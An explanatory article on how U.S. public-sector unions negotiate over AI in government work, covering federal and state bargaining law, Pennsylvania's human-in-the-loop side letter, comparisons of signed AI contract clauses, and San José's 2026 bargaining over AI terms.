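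The same is true of the reviewer's time. The FLRA treats the quantity, quality and timeliness of work as management decisions. The agency must bargain over its procedures for developing performance standards, but not over limits on what the standards require. If the agency requires Ruth to clear 60 denials a day, her union has a stronger case for requesting notice of the quota than for requesting a lower one.

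Unions sometimes win substantive terms that help employees meet a quota. The passport union, for instance, successfully defended a proposal that let specialists skip certain Social Security checks on children's applications. The proposal gave employees more time for other work, and the burden was small because the department's own manual already made those checks unnecessary. The benefit to the public would depend on how specialists used the time they saved.

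Unions can also get a review duty into a contract by bargaining for a clause that requires agencies to follow applicable laws when they assign work. Agencies must already follow those laws, but the clause could make a binding rule like SNAP's merit-staff requirement a contract duty too.

An agency can also agree to a permissive term. It may withdraw from talks on that term at any time before there is a deal, but once it signs, the term is binding for the life of the agreement, and the union can enforce it in arbitration. When the agreement ends, the union has to ask again, because the agency's earlier consent does not make the subject mandatory.

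An existing contract can also limit the duty to bargain. Under the FLRA's "covered by" doctrine, an agency need not bargain again over a subject that the parties have already settled. A broad, decades-old article on new technology could give an agency grounds to refuse to bargain over AI, unless the article provides for more bargaining. A union with such an article has reason to check whether it has already given up the right to bargain over the tool.

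Some federal unions want Congress to remove the uncertainty. IFPTE Local 777's *2026 Legislative Priority* (2026) asks for an amendment, or at least a formal statement of Congress's view, making clear that AI affecting working conditions is a mandatory subject of bargaining. Unions and agencies could still disagree about whether that wording covers systems that mainly affect the public.

### Washington State's ban on bargaining over technology

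States write their own rules for their employees, and Washington's limit bargaining over technology more than the federal rules do. Its Personnel System Reform Act of 2002 expanded bargaining for state civil servants but also listed management rights over which the state "shall not bargain", including "the use of technology" (Revised Code of Washington, section 41.80.040).

Under the federal statute, technology is a permissive subject of bargaining, so an agency can agree to limits on an AI tool if its caseworkers persuade it to. Washington State's law prohibits bargaining over the use of technology for the employees it covers. A state agency runs the food benefits program there. If Ruth worked for that agency, an approval clause that controlled how it used its AI could exceed the state's legal authority to bargain, even if her manager and the governor supported the clause.

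The ban doesn't necessarily cover every effect of new technology. Pay, hours and working conditions are still subject to bargaining under the same chapter, so a union could argue that it may negotiate over training or workload after the state installs a tool. Its proposal would have to avoid the decision to use the tool, so a request for training on how to review denials would be safer than a rule that every denial needs a review.

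The restriction also depends on who the employer is. City and county employees in Washington generally bargain under a different chapter, 41.56, which has no matching list. A state employee and a county employee who review recommendations from the same software could therefore have different rights to bargain over it. House Bill 1622 proposed to change the bargaining rules for AI.

### Effects bargaining in California

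In California, counties run the food benefits program, so Ruth would bargain under the Meyers-Milias-Brown Act, the state's labor law for local government. Section 3504 of the Government Code covers wages, hours and other conditions of employment, but excludes the "merits, necessity, or organization" of a public service. It doesn't single out technology. Whether a county must bargain over an AI decision depends on how the decision affects employees and how much bargaining would interfere with public policy.

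Even when an employer can make a decision alone, the union can bargain over its effects. The leading case is *International Association of Fire Fighters, Local 188 v. Public Employment Relations Board*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2011. The city of Richmond had laid off firefighters to save money. The court held that the city could decide on layoffs without bargaining but had to give the union a chance to bargain over how the layoffs were carried out and their effects on the workload and safety of the remaining firefighters.

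By the same reasoning, a county might be free to buy an AI tool but have to negotiate over training, workload and how the tool affects discipline. Ruth's union would have a good argument for notice, since it cannot bargain over effects it doesn't know about. The approval clause would be harder to argue for. The union could present it as a way to manage the tool's risks to caseworkers, but the county would say that who makes the final decision is a matter of public policy.

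California also has a threshold. In *Claremont Police Officers Association v. City of Claremont* (2006), the state supreme court considered a city's requirement that officers record information about vehicle stops for a study of racial profiling. The form took about two minutes. The court found no significant adverse effect on working conditions, so the city did not have to bargain over it. An AI tool that added two minutes to each of Ruth's 60 files would take up two hours of her day, which would be much harder for a county to dismiss.

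That makes workload the California union's most useful means of getting better review. If the county has caseworkers check the AI's denials, the union can demand talks about how many each person handles in a shift. The county can insist on 60, but under the reasoning in the Richmond case it would have trouble refusing to discuss the number.

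## What does Pennsylvania's human-in-the-loop agreement require?

In March 2025 Pennsylvania signed an AI agreement with Local 668 of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which represents nearly 10,000 state employees. Many of them do work like Ruth's in benefits and social services. The union probably could not have forced the state to bargain, because Pennsylvania's Public Employe Relations Act excuses public employers from bargaining over the "utilization of technology". If a union asks, employers have to meet and discuss how a technology policy affects employees, but they don't have to sign anything.

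The talks led to two documents. Governor Josh Shapiro published a letter with eight commitments to state employees, but the letter is not a contract. His Office of Administration also signed a contract with Local 668, in the form of a side letter.

### From a pilot to an agreement

In January 2024 the state announced a trial of ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot. Steve Catanese, Local 668's president, saw a familiar threat to his members' jobs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI*. He asked the state for an agreement with job protections, and the two sides negotiated one over the following winter. Michelle Miller of Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy and Cynthia Conti-Cook of Resistance Labs advised the union. The main contract had more than two years left, so the parties added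 the AI terms in a side letter instead of reopening it.

The trial ran from March 2024 to March 2025 and involved 175 employees from 14 agencies, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They included lawyers and construction project managers. Participants reported saving an average of 95 minutes a day on the days they used the tool, according to a Commonwealth of Pennsylvania announcement. The figure is based on their own estimates, and the state got direct feedback from 136 of the 175.

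Some of the problems reported in Pennsylvania's ChatGPT trial would matter a great deal in a benefits office. Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania governor says AI has ‘real promise’* (2025) mentions errors extracting text from a PDF and trouble producing accurate citations. A caseworker who relied on a faulty extraction could enter the wrong income for a family. The state's report on the trial, Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (2025), concluded that ChatGPT is "not a substitute" for employees' experience.

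The state then expanded access quickly. By late 2025, more than 1,500 employees had completed the required training, according to another state announcement. The state's *Timeline of AI Milestones* puts the number at over 3,000 by April 2026. In August 2026, the Inquirer reported more than 3,000 users, with another 6,000 employees in training. Only 721 of the users had ChatGPT Enterprise, which costs the state $25 per person a month. Most of the others used tools at no extra cost to the state.

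### The governor's letter

In a letter of March 21, 2025, Shapiro made promises to state employees generally, most of whom have a union. Route Fifty quotes two of them. The administration will "include union-covered employees in future potential pilot programs and initiatives", and it will adopt generative AI to improve efficiency and productivity, "not with the agenda of substituting Commonwealth employees with AI".

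The promise about substitution concerns the administration's motive, unlike the no-layoff clause postal workers had. An agency could leave jobs vacant because AI had reduced the work, or cut staff to save money and then use AI to cope, and still say it never set out to replace anyone. A governor can also withdraw a letter he issued on his own. Because arbitrators apply contracts, a union would struggle to bring a case based on the letter alone.

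The side letter covers fewer people but gives them more protection. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on responsible uses of AI, interviewed officials and the union's president for *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed to AI protections*, which describes the side letter as binding and includes its text as an annex. The agreement applies to Local 668's state members, about one in eight of the nearly 80,000 people working under the governor. The American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees has its own contracts with the state, so its members would have to rely on the governor's letter and state policy unless their union won a similar agreement. Local 668's leaders recommend "patterning", in which other unions use an existing agreement as a model for their own.

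### What must the human do?

The Inquirer quotes the side letter's main term, the state's "human in the loop" commitment, under which "human workers oversee, review, and guide generative AI tool outputs". The stated purpose is "to ensure accuracy, fairness, and compliance with workplace standards".

The word "review" gives the union something it can enforce. Suppose Ruth worked in Pennsylvania and her agency used a generative tool to write denial notices. If a supervisor mailed 200 of them unread, the union could argue that nobody had reviewed the output. Its case would be much stronger than under a promise that staff will "remain involved". The stated purpose would help too, because ensuring that a notice is accurate requires checking it against the applicant's file.

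But suppose the supervisor opened all 200 notices in an hour, spending 18 seconds on each. The quoted sentence doesn't set a minimum review time or require the reviewer to open the file. An arbitrator would have to decide whether a glance counts as a review. The union could cite the words "ensure accuracy", while the state could reply that the contract leaves the method to management.

The sentence also doesn't specify who does the reviewing. "Human workers" could include supervisors or a contractor's employees, so the agency might take the task away from Ruth without breaking this term. "Guide" suggests that a reviewer can change what the tool produces, but the quoted words don't give Ruth the final decision if she thinks a recommended denial is wrong and her supervisor disagrees.

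State policy already requires human involvement in work that generative AI produces, so the side letter partly repeats existing rules. The repetition is still useful because the state reviews its AI policies every year and can rewrite them on its own, whereas it would normally need the union's agreement to change a contract term.

### A public employee is a person

The agreement also affirms that a public employee is a person, which Catanese told the Inquirer was particularly important to the union. *Bargaining Victory* (Miller and Conti-Cook, 2025) lists a corresponding definition of generative AI as a tool.

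These definitions could matter if a vendor started selling an "AI caseworker". The state would find it hard to claim that the software had filled a vacant position or satisfied a rule requiring an employee to interview applicants. Catanese connected the definition to wanting an employer that sees a long-term role for humans.

A definition doesn't reserve any particular task for people, though, or set a number of employees. If the agency lost half its caseworkers and gave the rest twice as many files, every employee would still be a person, but applicants would get less careful reviews.

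The accounts of the agreement by the Inquirer, Partnership on AI and the union's advisers don't describe a minimum staffing level or a guarantee against layoffs. Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers* studied this agreement alongside two from Ireland and Italy, and concluded that labor leaders may need more help to design adequate long-term protection against losing jobs to AI.

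### Protection from bias

Miller and Conti-Cook also list safeguards against "disparate impacts" on protected classes, and monitoring for them. A disparate impact occurs when a practice harms one group more than others, intentionally or not. For example, a tool might misread documents from applicants with limited English more often than those from other people. This term could help the public more than any other in the agreement, because a caseworker who reviews one file at a time may never notice such a pattern.

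How much the bias safeguards add depends on which document contains them. The advisers describe the partnership "as outlined in a letter from Governor Shapiro" and don't separate his commitments from the side letter's terms. If the safeguards are only in the governor's letter, they add little to existing rules, because Shapiro's 2023 executive order already directs agencies to use generative AI without unlawful discrimination and to test for bias (*4 Pa. Code § 7.993*). If they are in the side letter, the union may be able to enforce a duty that previously depended on the administration policing itself.

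In either case, monitoring helps applicants only if someone acts on the results. The advisers' short summary leaves out who does the testing, whether the union sees the findings, and what happens to a tool that fails.

### Are there humans at every step?

The advisers go further and say the human-in-the-loop protections put humans "at every step in the process, not just the end point". That would be a major achievement, because a person who sees only the final recommendation can't easily tell whether the tool skipped a document, and has no influence over how the agency set the tool up.

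The sentence the Inquirer quotes supports only part of this. A worker can "guide" a chatbot by writing its instructions and asking for corrections, so the clause plausibly covers more than approving the final result. But workers must oversee, review and guide the tool's "outputs", and the choice of vendor, the data used to build the tool and the threshold at which it flags a case all come earlier. The agreement would need another term to put a human at those steps. The joint committee might give workers some influence there, but advising on a tool is different from checking each stage of its work.

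Pennsylvania already uses AI that deals with the public without an employee at every step. In June 2025, its labor department rebuilt the chatbots that answer questions about unemployment benefits and taxes. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government* explains that the AI matches each question to a preapproved answer and transfers the user to a live representative if none fits. After the rebuild, the benefits chatbot handled about 65% more customers entirely by itself.

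Having people write or approve every answer in advance is a sensible precaution, because it keeps the chatbot from inventing a benefits rule. But no employee has to watch the conversation, and the chatbot could still match a question to the wrong answer, which the customer might accept.

The Department of Human Services uses AI to check documents that clients upload. Between October 2025 and spring 2026, it scanned nearly 400,000 documents and flagged about 30% for problems such as blurriness or irrelevance. *How Pennsylvania achieved a successful AI rollout* (Nihill, 2026) reports that the tool lets SNAP applicants replace a bad scan before they submit it. That could prevent delays and spare caseworkers some tedious work, but the state's announcement gives no figure for mistaken warnings. If the tool wrongly flagged a pay stub as irrelevant, the applicant might leave it out, and the caseworker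 reviewing the file would never see it.

### Which systems does the clause cover?

The human-in-the-loop clause may not apply to either of these tools, because the quoted wording covers only generative AI, which produces new text, images or code in response to instructions. Governments also automate decisions with software that applies fixed rules or predicts a score from past cases. The Pennsylvania chatbots don't generate new answers, so the state would have a good argument that they fall outside the clause.

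Older software has caused some of the worst failures in benefits programs. The Pennsylvania clause would not have covered MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment software, and it probably wouldn't cover a risk score like the one Nevada bought for SNAP cases. A caseworker might find such a score more persuasive than a chatbot's paragraph, yet have no contractual right to review it.

Whether the clause covers Ruth's tool depends on how the tool works. The clause would probably apply if the tool used a language model to read her files and write a recommendation, but probably not if it calculated a score and displayed "deny" whenever the score passed a limit. An applicant would lose the same food aid in both cases. The agency could even switch from one kind of tool to the other through a software update, without changing the button on Ruth's screen.

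The state's own AI policy is broader in this respect. A Commonwealth of Pennsylvania policy document refers to "algorithmic" decision-making systems as well as AI, and it indicates that agencies will have to explain what an algorithm is for and what kind of data it uses. The union could ask for the same scope in its contract. A clause covering any automated recommendation that affects a person's benefits would avoid arguments about how the vendor built the tool.

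For now, state policy also bars employees from entering personally identifying, confidential or nonpublic information into generative AI interfaces, so they cannot paste a family's application into a chatbot. Catanese said that some members believe the tools could lighten their workload, but that the current uses and the limits on data leave some of those benefits unclear. The restriction protects applicants' privacy, but it may also leave the human-in-the-loop clause with little effect on eligibility decisions until the state allows generative tools to handle case files.

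### What has the joint committee done?

The side letter formally establishes the Generative AI Labor and Management Collaboration Group, the worker board mentioned earlier. Its members are employees represented by Local 668 and managers from the Department of Human Services. The state reports that the group meets regularly.

The advisers wrote that the board "will oversee implementation" of generative AI. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Leads the Way in Responsible, Ethical Use of AI* describes a smaller role, which is to keep evaluating uses of AI with employees' perspectives in mind. Neither account mentions a power to block a tool. According to the state, a separate Generative AI Governing Board oversees its AI policy, and the listed members of that board are all state officials.

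The group's best-documented work concerns COMPASS, Pennsylvania's online system for applying for benefits. In 2025 the group's members discussed how AI could help caseworkers. The state says it used their input in changes to COMPASS meant to improve customer service, reduce the SNAP error rate and speed up applications.

This account comes from the state, which has an interest in showing that its partnership works. The announcement doesn't name any change that workers proposed or any that managers dropped because workers objected. It also doesn't give before-and-after error rates, though these would leave out wrongful denials anyway. Still, caseworkers who use the system every day had a regular way to tell managers what was wrong with it, which many public employees lack.

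The state's description of the group mentions managers only from human services, but the labor department runs the unemployment chatbots. Local 668 also represents the referees who hear unemployment appeals. They could presumably spot a run of appeals caused by bad chatbot advice, but they would have to go outside the group to reach the managers in charge of the chatbots.

### Who could enforce the agreement?

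If an agency ignored the clause, Local 668's ability to take the dispute to arbitration would depend largely on whether the Pennsylvania side letter incorporates the main contract's grievance procedure. If it does, the union could ask an arbitrator to order the agency to review the tool's outputs. Otherwise, the union might have to persuade the Office of Administration informally or try another legal claim. Calling a side letter "binding" doesn't settle the question, because some side letters exclude arbitration or send disputes to a committee.

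That office negotiated the side letter and is leading the expansion of AI. It also represents state agencies in grievance arbitration, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Collective Bargaining / M&D*. The union would therefore be complaining to the people most committed to the program, which is why an outside arbitrator would matter.

A benefits applicant normally couldn't invoke the agreement. When it was announced, Catanese said it would protect "both public employees and citizens", and applicants may well benefit if caseworkers catch mistakes. But an applicant who appealed a denial would have to show that the denial was wrong under the program's rules. Proving that nobody had reviewed the notice, though the side letter required it, wouldn't by itself entitle her to food aid.

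An applicant might not know that AI was involved. State policy requires agencies to disclose AI when a customer interacts with it directly. If a caseworker drafts a letter with ChatGPT, the agency might not have to disclose the AI, because the applicant deals with the caseworker. Then only the agency's staff would know enough to complain.

### What happens in 2027?

The agreement has no end date, according to Miller and Conti-Cook, who hoped negotiations would continue after Shapiro leaves office. Local 668's main contract with the state runs from July 1, 2023 to June 30, 2027. The union's separate agreements for supervisors and unemployment referees end the same day.

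A side letter with no end date may continue after the main contract expires if it stands on its own, but it may need to be renewed with the contract if it is only a supplement. Either side can propose changes in the next round of talks. Because the state generally doesn't have to bargain over its use of technology, Local 668 may have to offer something in return to keep or strengthen the clause.

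The Philadelphia Inquirer in August 2026 and Nihill in September described the AI program but didn't mention a grievance over the agreement or talks to renew it. The lack of a reported grievance isn't strong evidence that the state has complied, since unions and employers often settle grievances without publicity.

Catanese told the Inquirer that the agreement isn't "fully guaranteed forever," but said almost no other public employees in the country had even this much protection. He expects the union will have to keep watch as the technology advances. In the same article, Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, questioned whether the humans in the loop have enough training to identify subtle errors. Employees must complete a course on responsible AI before they get access to the tools, but the quoted clause doesn't mention training.

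In the 2027 talks, the union could ask for more precise terms, such as a review clause that covers scoring systems, a minimum time for each file, and a caseworker's right to reject a recommendation. The state could agree to all three, but it could probably decline to bargain over the clause on scoring systems.

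## What do other government contracts say about AI?

Nobody keeps a complete record of AI terms in public contracts, so it is hard to check Catanese's claim that almost no other public employees have this much protection. The best starting point is *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025), an online inventory at the UC Berkeley Labor Center. Kresge reviewed over 500 union contracts and collected technology provisions from more than 175 of them. Some are recent clauses about digital tools, and others are long-standing provisions that still apply to new tools. She offers them as information about what unions have negotiated, not as model language.

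Dividing 175 by 500 does not show that 35% of contracts cover AI, because the inventory, like Kresge's 2020 report, collects examples from both government and business instead of a random sample, and many technology provisions never mention AI. A count of contracts also gives an agreement for 100 librarians the same weight as one for 10,000 state employees. Counting only the public-sector entries would not solve most of these problems. Other collections, such as the Digital Bargaining Hub listed in DAIR Institute's *Contract Language*, also gather examples for negotiators to adapt.

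### What union members report

For *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) had the polling firm YouGov interview 1,634 union members about their contracts in January and February 2025. He did not read the contracts himself. About 38% of members reported at least one provision on automated management or surveillance, with no large difference between the public and private sectors. Advance notice was the most common provision, and a right to see the collected data was the least common.

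Nearly half of the members did not know enough about their contract to answer. Some of them probably have protections they've never heard of, and some members who did answer may have misremembered. Not knowing the contract is also a problem because an employee who doesn't know about a clause won't notice when the employer breaks it.

The contract questions were all about tools that track workers, and none covered whether a person must review an AI decision about a member of the public. Someone in Ruth's job could have reported every protection on the list and still had no right to review a denial.

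### Seven signed agreements

A toolkit from the American Federation of Teachers (AFT, 2026) quotes contract terms on AI that its affiliates have won, and NEA News' *Bargaining AI in Higher Ed* quotes several more. *Examples of Memoranda of Understanding in Collective Bargaining Agreements Related to AI*, by the National Center for the Study of Collective Bargaining in Higher Education, explains how some of these terms work. The table compares seven agreements that public employers have signed.

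| Employer and union | Date | Main duties | Whose decisions are covered? | Can the union grieve a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City University of New York (CUNY); Professional Staff Congress | 2023–27 | An employee with an instructional title must teach every course; a committee discusses technology | The university's choice of who teaches students | Not specified in the clause |
| Oregon State University; United Academics | 2024–29 | A joint committee of at least six people must meet each year to discuss generative AI | Management decisions that affect faculty working conditions | The letter preserves the union's usual contract rights |
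| Heartland Community College; Heartland Faculty Association | 2025 | A committee reviews AI tools and policies and makes recommendations; the college gives it information on request | College decisions on teaching, grading and academic integrity | Not specified in the clause |
| Miami University (Ohio); Faculty Alliance of Miami | 2025 | A committee must discuss how to review AI's impact | University decisions that affect faculty and librarians | Yes, up to arbitration |
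| University of Michigan; Lecturers' Employee Organization | 2025–29 | Librarians, archivists and curators decide when AI is appropriate for their tasks; the university may not imitate their voice or likeness without consent | Employees' decisions about their own work | Not specified in the clause |
| St. Paul schools; St. Paul Federation of Educators | 2025 | No job cuts that are an immediate and foreseeable result of generative AI; no discipline based solely on AI data | School officials' decisions about employees | Not specified in the clause |
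| Eastern Illinois University; University Professionals of Illinois | 2026 | No layoffs or reduced appointments as a direct result of generative AI | University decisions about jobs | Not specified in the clause |

A contract's general grievance procedure may cover a clause that doesn't mention grievances. This is less certain for a separate memorandum, such as Pennsylvania's side letter.

Five of the seven agreements rely on committees or other labor-management discussions, and two explicitly restrict job cuts. None of the terms in the table requires a person to review an AI system's output before it affects a student or anyone else outside the workforce. The Pennsylvania side letter is unusual in imposing a duty to review what generative AI produces.

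The seven agreements show what kinds of promises employers have signed, but not how often they sign them, because lists of union wins leave out contracts with no AI terms. Six of the seven come from higher education and the other from a school district, partly because AFT and NEA publicize what their own affiliates win. Hertel-Fernandez found that education workers were among the least likely to report provisions on automated management, so teachers' and professors' contracts may be a poor guide to the rest of government, such as police departments and benefits agencies.

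Many unions are still asking for AI protections. MAPE, a union of Minnesota state professionals, listed them among its open proposals in its *State of Bargaining High-level summary*. Franklin (2026) reports in *Professor Claude?* that University of Pittsburgh faculty rallied before a bargaining session in September 2026, and that unions there were seeking limits on AI teachers and evaluators.

### How strong are the job protections?

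The promises against layoffs differ in how closely the union must tie a job cut to AI. Eastern Illinois University may not lay off union-represented employees "as a direct result" of using generative AI. St. Paul's schools may not eliminate employees as an "immediate and foreseeable result" of adopting it. Rowan College in New Jersey may not reduce the number of employees "based solely upon the College's use of AI".

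Suppose a college buys an AI tutor and cuts four positions a year later, citing both lower enrollment and less demand for tutoring. Under "solely", the college would only have to show that enrollment was one of its reasons. The union would have a better chance under "direct result", but it would still have to prove that the tutor caused the cuts. A claim in St. Paul might fail on the word "immediate" because a year had passed.

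Another sentence in Rowan's clause, which may be stronger, bars AI "in all forms" from causing the replacement or displacement of employees or reducing their base workload. This covers scoring systems and older software as well as chatbots. The St. Paul and Eastern Illinois job protections, like Pennsylvania's review clause, apply only to generative AI.

The Rowan union's president, William Whitfield, worries about students as well as jobs. He told NEA News that faculty can imagine chatbots advising students, or language models comparing papers with a rubric to "spit out grades". But the quoted clause protects positions and workloads. If a professor kept the same teaching load while software graded the essays, the union might struggle to show a breach, even if the grades were wrong.

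The St. Paul contract addresses some automated judgments about teachers. An educator cannot lose a job, face an involuntary transfer or receive a bad evaluation "solely on the basis" of AI-generated data. A principal could still use an AI score alongside a classroom visit, and the quoted words don't specify how much weight the visit must have. They also don't give comparable protection to a pupil whose work an AI detector flags as cheating.

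The St. Paul union had to persist to get even this much. Its president, Leah VanDassor, recalled that the district didn't want to discuss AI and suggested looking at it in five years.

### A human instructor for every course

CUNY's contract comes closest to reserving a public service for people. It requires the instructor of record for every course, in person or online, to hold an Instructional Staff title. James Davis, president of the Professional Staff Congress, said the union wanted a commitment to human instruction for every class and emphasized how many CUNY students come from underserved communities.

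A student benefits from this clause without having to prove that AI would have taught the course badly. Compliance is also easy to check, because the university either assigned an employee to the course or didn't. Ruth's union could copy the idea with a clause requiring the agency to name a caseworker for every application.

CUNY's clause secures a job for a human instructor, but naming a person doesn't determine how much of the work that person does. The instructor could use software to write the lectures, answer questions and suggest grades without violating the clause. Similarly, a caseworker could be named on 500 files while software did most of the work. To secure much human judgment, the clause needs a separate rule on grading or student contact.

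Illinois has addressed the same concern through legislation. HB1859, a measure that AFT lists, bars courses from using AI as "the sole source of instruction" in place of a faculty member. That wording addresses instruction more directly than a job title does, but it still allows AI to do most of the teaching.

The Professional Staff Congress also wanted protections for professional employees who work outside the classroom. It failed to win them in 2025, and Davis promised to return to the issue. These employees' jobs may be more exposed than professors' jobs, because the human-instructor clause doesn't protect them.

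### What can a committee do?

The Miami University agreement shows how a right to arbitration can be limited by the duties it enforces. The National Center reports that the union can take violations to arbitration. But the university's main duty is to meet and discuss a process for reviewing AI's impact, and it "may" consider guidelines that the committee proposes. An arbitrator could order managers to meet if they refused, but there might be no violation if they met, listened and rejected every proposal.

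Oregon State's committee has a similar limit. It must meet at least once a year unless the parties agree on another schedule, so the university could introduce several AI tools between meetings. The committee has equal numbers from each side, and its members should know something about generative AI. The letter preserves the union's other contract rights, including the right to negotiate over the effects of a change.

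Heartland's committee has better access to information. The college must disclose, at the committee's request, vendor contracts, what a tool is meant to do, how it collects data and how it might affect faculty or student learning. The committee also monitors student equity and makes formal recommendations about AI in grading. A faculty member who suspected that a grading tool penalized students for their dialect could ask what data it used and make a recommendation to management, though the college could still keep the tool.

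Heartland's agreement is the most useful of the seven as a model for a benefits office. If Ruth's union had the same right to information, it could find out whether the vendor designed the tool to recommend denials or only to sort files, and whether the vendor had promised an error rate. Ruth could then compare that rate with the mistakes she sees on her screen.

The National Center warns that relying on a committee can lead a union to waive its right to bargain over new technology. An employer might argue that the union agreed to discuss the subject in committee instead of negotiating over it. A union can reduce this risk with one sentence stating that it keeps its bargaining rights.

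Even a vague requirement to discuss AI can delay its use. The contract at the Community Colleges of Spokane, in Washington State, requires both sides to "engage in discussions surrounding AI going forward". Jason Eggerman, the faculty union's president, told NEA News that staff then decided not to turn on new AI features in the online learning system because nobody had discussed them. He sees this as proof that the contract already works. Presumably the college could still turn the features on after a discussion, but even a delay has some value when a vendor's update could otherwise take effect overnight.

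Employees at the University of California appear to have secured more than an annual discussion. *University of California IT employees form biggest tech worker union* reports that members of UPTE, the university's technical employees' union, have a right to bargain over the introduction of new AI tools. The university could still reject the union's proposals. UPTE's president, Dan Russell, argued that consultants who recommend AI to the university lack its employees' expertise, and that quick decisions to cut labor create "a more vulnerable system". *We Just Formed the Largest Tech Union in America* (Belasco, 2026) also presents the union as a way for IT workers to resist dubious uses of AI.

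### A librarian's right to decide

The University of Michigan's agreement for librarians, archivists and curators leaves "the appropriate use of AI" in their work to their professional judgment. If a chatbot recommends an unreliable source to a student, a librarian can ignore the recommendation and look for a better source. The clause doesn't require her to justify her decision to a supervisor first.

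Pennsylvania's human-in-the-loop clause doesn't clearly give reviewers this authority. If Ruth's contract gave her the same discretion as the librarians, she could work through a complicated application herself instead of starting from the tool's answer.

However, the clause covers AI that assists employees with their tasks, so it might not apply to a system that takes over a task. For example, if the university put a chatbot on the library's website, students might stop asking librarians for help. The agreement provides for discussions about using AI to replace or automate employees' judgment, but a discussion is a much weaker protection than the discretion librarians have over their own work. In a benefits office, the equivalent problem would be a tool that denied simple cases before Ruth saw them.

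### San José's unions ask for more

San José, California, published the proposals it exchanged with its employees' unions in 2026, so readers can see how an AI clause shrank during bargaining. A signed contract alone doesn't show what a union asked for and failed to get.

IFPTE Local 21 represents engineers, architects, maintenance supervisors and managers at the city. Its three bargaining units have about 1,100 full-time positions, according to City of San José's *Labor Relations Information*. On March 19 it proposed a new contract article, IFPTE Local 21's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Change* (2026), with far-reaching terms:

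- The city would notify the union at least 180 days before seeking a vendor, and could not buy or test the technology until bargaining was complete.
- Employees could override automated recommendations when necessary to do their jobs, and the city could not discipline them solely for using their professional judgment.
- No employee would lose a job solely because of AI or automation.
- A joint committee would review systems for errors, bias and unreasonable workloads, and the union could consult independent experts.
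- The city would make reasonable efforts to provide known error rates, though not source code or trade secrets.

The committee would also have included community members, which is unusual because labor-management committees normally have no one to speak for the people who receive a service. The proposal didn't explain how the city would choose these members, and their role was to review and advise. Still, a resident could have asked how a system affected the public at a meeting where everyone else worked for the city or the union.

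Under the proposal, if the city and the union agreed that a system had serious problems, they would have to negotiate corrections, which could include shutting it down. The union could not have ordered a shutdown on its own. The strongest control was over timing, because the city would have had to finish bargaining before running even a pilot.

In its one-page *City Counterproposal to IFPTE Proposal #16* (2026), dated April 9, the City of San José accepted that AI should not be the sole factor in hiring, promotion, discipline or evaluation. It also offered one meeting a year with a senior official from its technology department. The limit on AI in personnel decisions would take effect only after all 12 of the city's recognized bargaining units had agreed to it.

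On May 7, IFPTE Local 21 submitted a much shorter version of its article. It kept the right to override recommendations, the restriction on layoffs and a duty to bargain before the city used a new system. It dropped the 180-day notice, the ban on early procurement, the joint committee, the access to error rates and the seats for community members. These included most of the terms that would have helped outsiders find out whether a system worked.

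The City of San José responded on May 21 by offering two additions. It would consider retraining and reassignment before any AI-related layoffs, and it would meet twice a year about job classifications that AI might affect. Because the city would only have to "consider" the alternatives, it could reject retraining as too expensive and go ahead with the layoffs.

A week later, City of San José's *2026 AEA Negotiations City Comprehensive Package Proposal C* (2026) described AI as a tool that employees may use and added a sentence making them "ultimately responsible for the accuracy and caliber of their work". The city offered this instead of the power to reject a machine's recommendation, which the union had requested.

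That responsibility could encourage careful checking, since an engineer who knows she will answer for a faulty calculation has a reason to redo it by hand. But the offer didn't give her extra time to do so or protect her if her manager preferred the software's answer, so she could be blamed for the mistakes of a system she had no right to overrule.

The same package included a revised city AI policy, which has stronger protections for the public than the proposed side letter. It bans fully automated decisions made without meaningful human oversight if they substantially affect a person's rights or safety. Staff who learn that an AI system has caused harm must report it within 24 hours. If a system stops producing a positive outcome, the city must stop using it unless the chief information officer grants an exception.

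The city's policy, which took effect in 2024, already banned fully automated decisions. The side letter describes the ban in its introduction, but its numbered promises don't commit the city to keeping it. To enforce the ban through the side letter, a union would have to argue that this description was a binding promise, and the city would have a good counterargument. Residents therefore depend mainly on the city's own policy for this protection.

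The May 28 offer was a package, so the union could not accept its AI terms and keep bargaining over wages. The city proposed raises of 2%, 2.5% and 2.5% while forecasting a $56 million shortfall for the first year. In that situation, negotiators have to decide how much pay they would give up for an override clause, and many members would probably choose the pay.

The city's June 4 offer still included the AI side letter (City of San José, *2026 AEA Negotiations City Comprehensive Package Proposal D*, 2026). Two weeks later, Local 21 and a larger AFSCME local had received the city's final offer and called for mediation, according to a union press release (PR Newswire, *Clock Ticking on San Jose Worker Contracts*, 2026). In August, thousands of city employees were voting on whether to authorize a strike (ABC7 San Francisco, *Thousands of San Jose city workers could go on strike*, 2026).

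In October the city reached a tentative three-year deal with the AFSCME local and Local 21's managers, up to 4,500 people in all. KQED's *San José Averts Strike With Tentative Labor Deal* reported raises of 3% a year and "safeguards on artificial intelligence use", with a city council vote expected before the end of the month. The unions probably won the rule that AI cannot be the sole factor in personnel decisions, since the city had offered it from the start. The override right and the restriction on layoffs are much less certain, because the city had offered neither by the end of May, more than two months after the union first asked for them.

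### What unions put in their model language

National unions also publish model clauses for their locals to propose. These show what a union would ask for if it didn't have to compromise. They are not contract terms, though the two can be hard to tell apart on a union's website.

The 26 model clauses from AFGE, the largest federal employees' union, begin with a promise that AI will "augment, not replace" employees' work. In another clause, the agency agrees that every use of AI has a more than trivial effect on working conditions. This would rule out one argument that federal agencies can use to avoid bargaining, that an AI tool is too minor to bargain over, as the FLRA considered the Skype memo to be.

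AFGE also wants a one-year pilot before an agency adopts any AI that affects working conditions. At the end, the parties would evaluate the tool's accuracy, cost, efficiency and effect on employees. A joint committee would have access to all the relevant data, and taking part would not waive the union's bargaining rights, which addresses the National Center's warning. The proposal doesn't set a maximum error rate, so a tool could do badly in the pilot without automatically failing.

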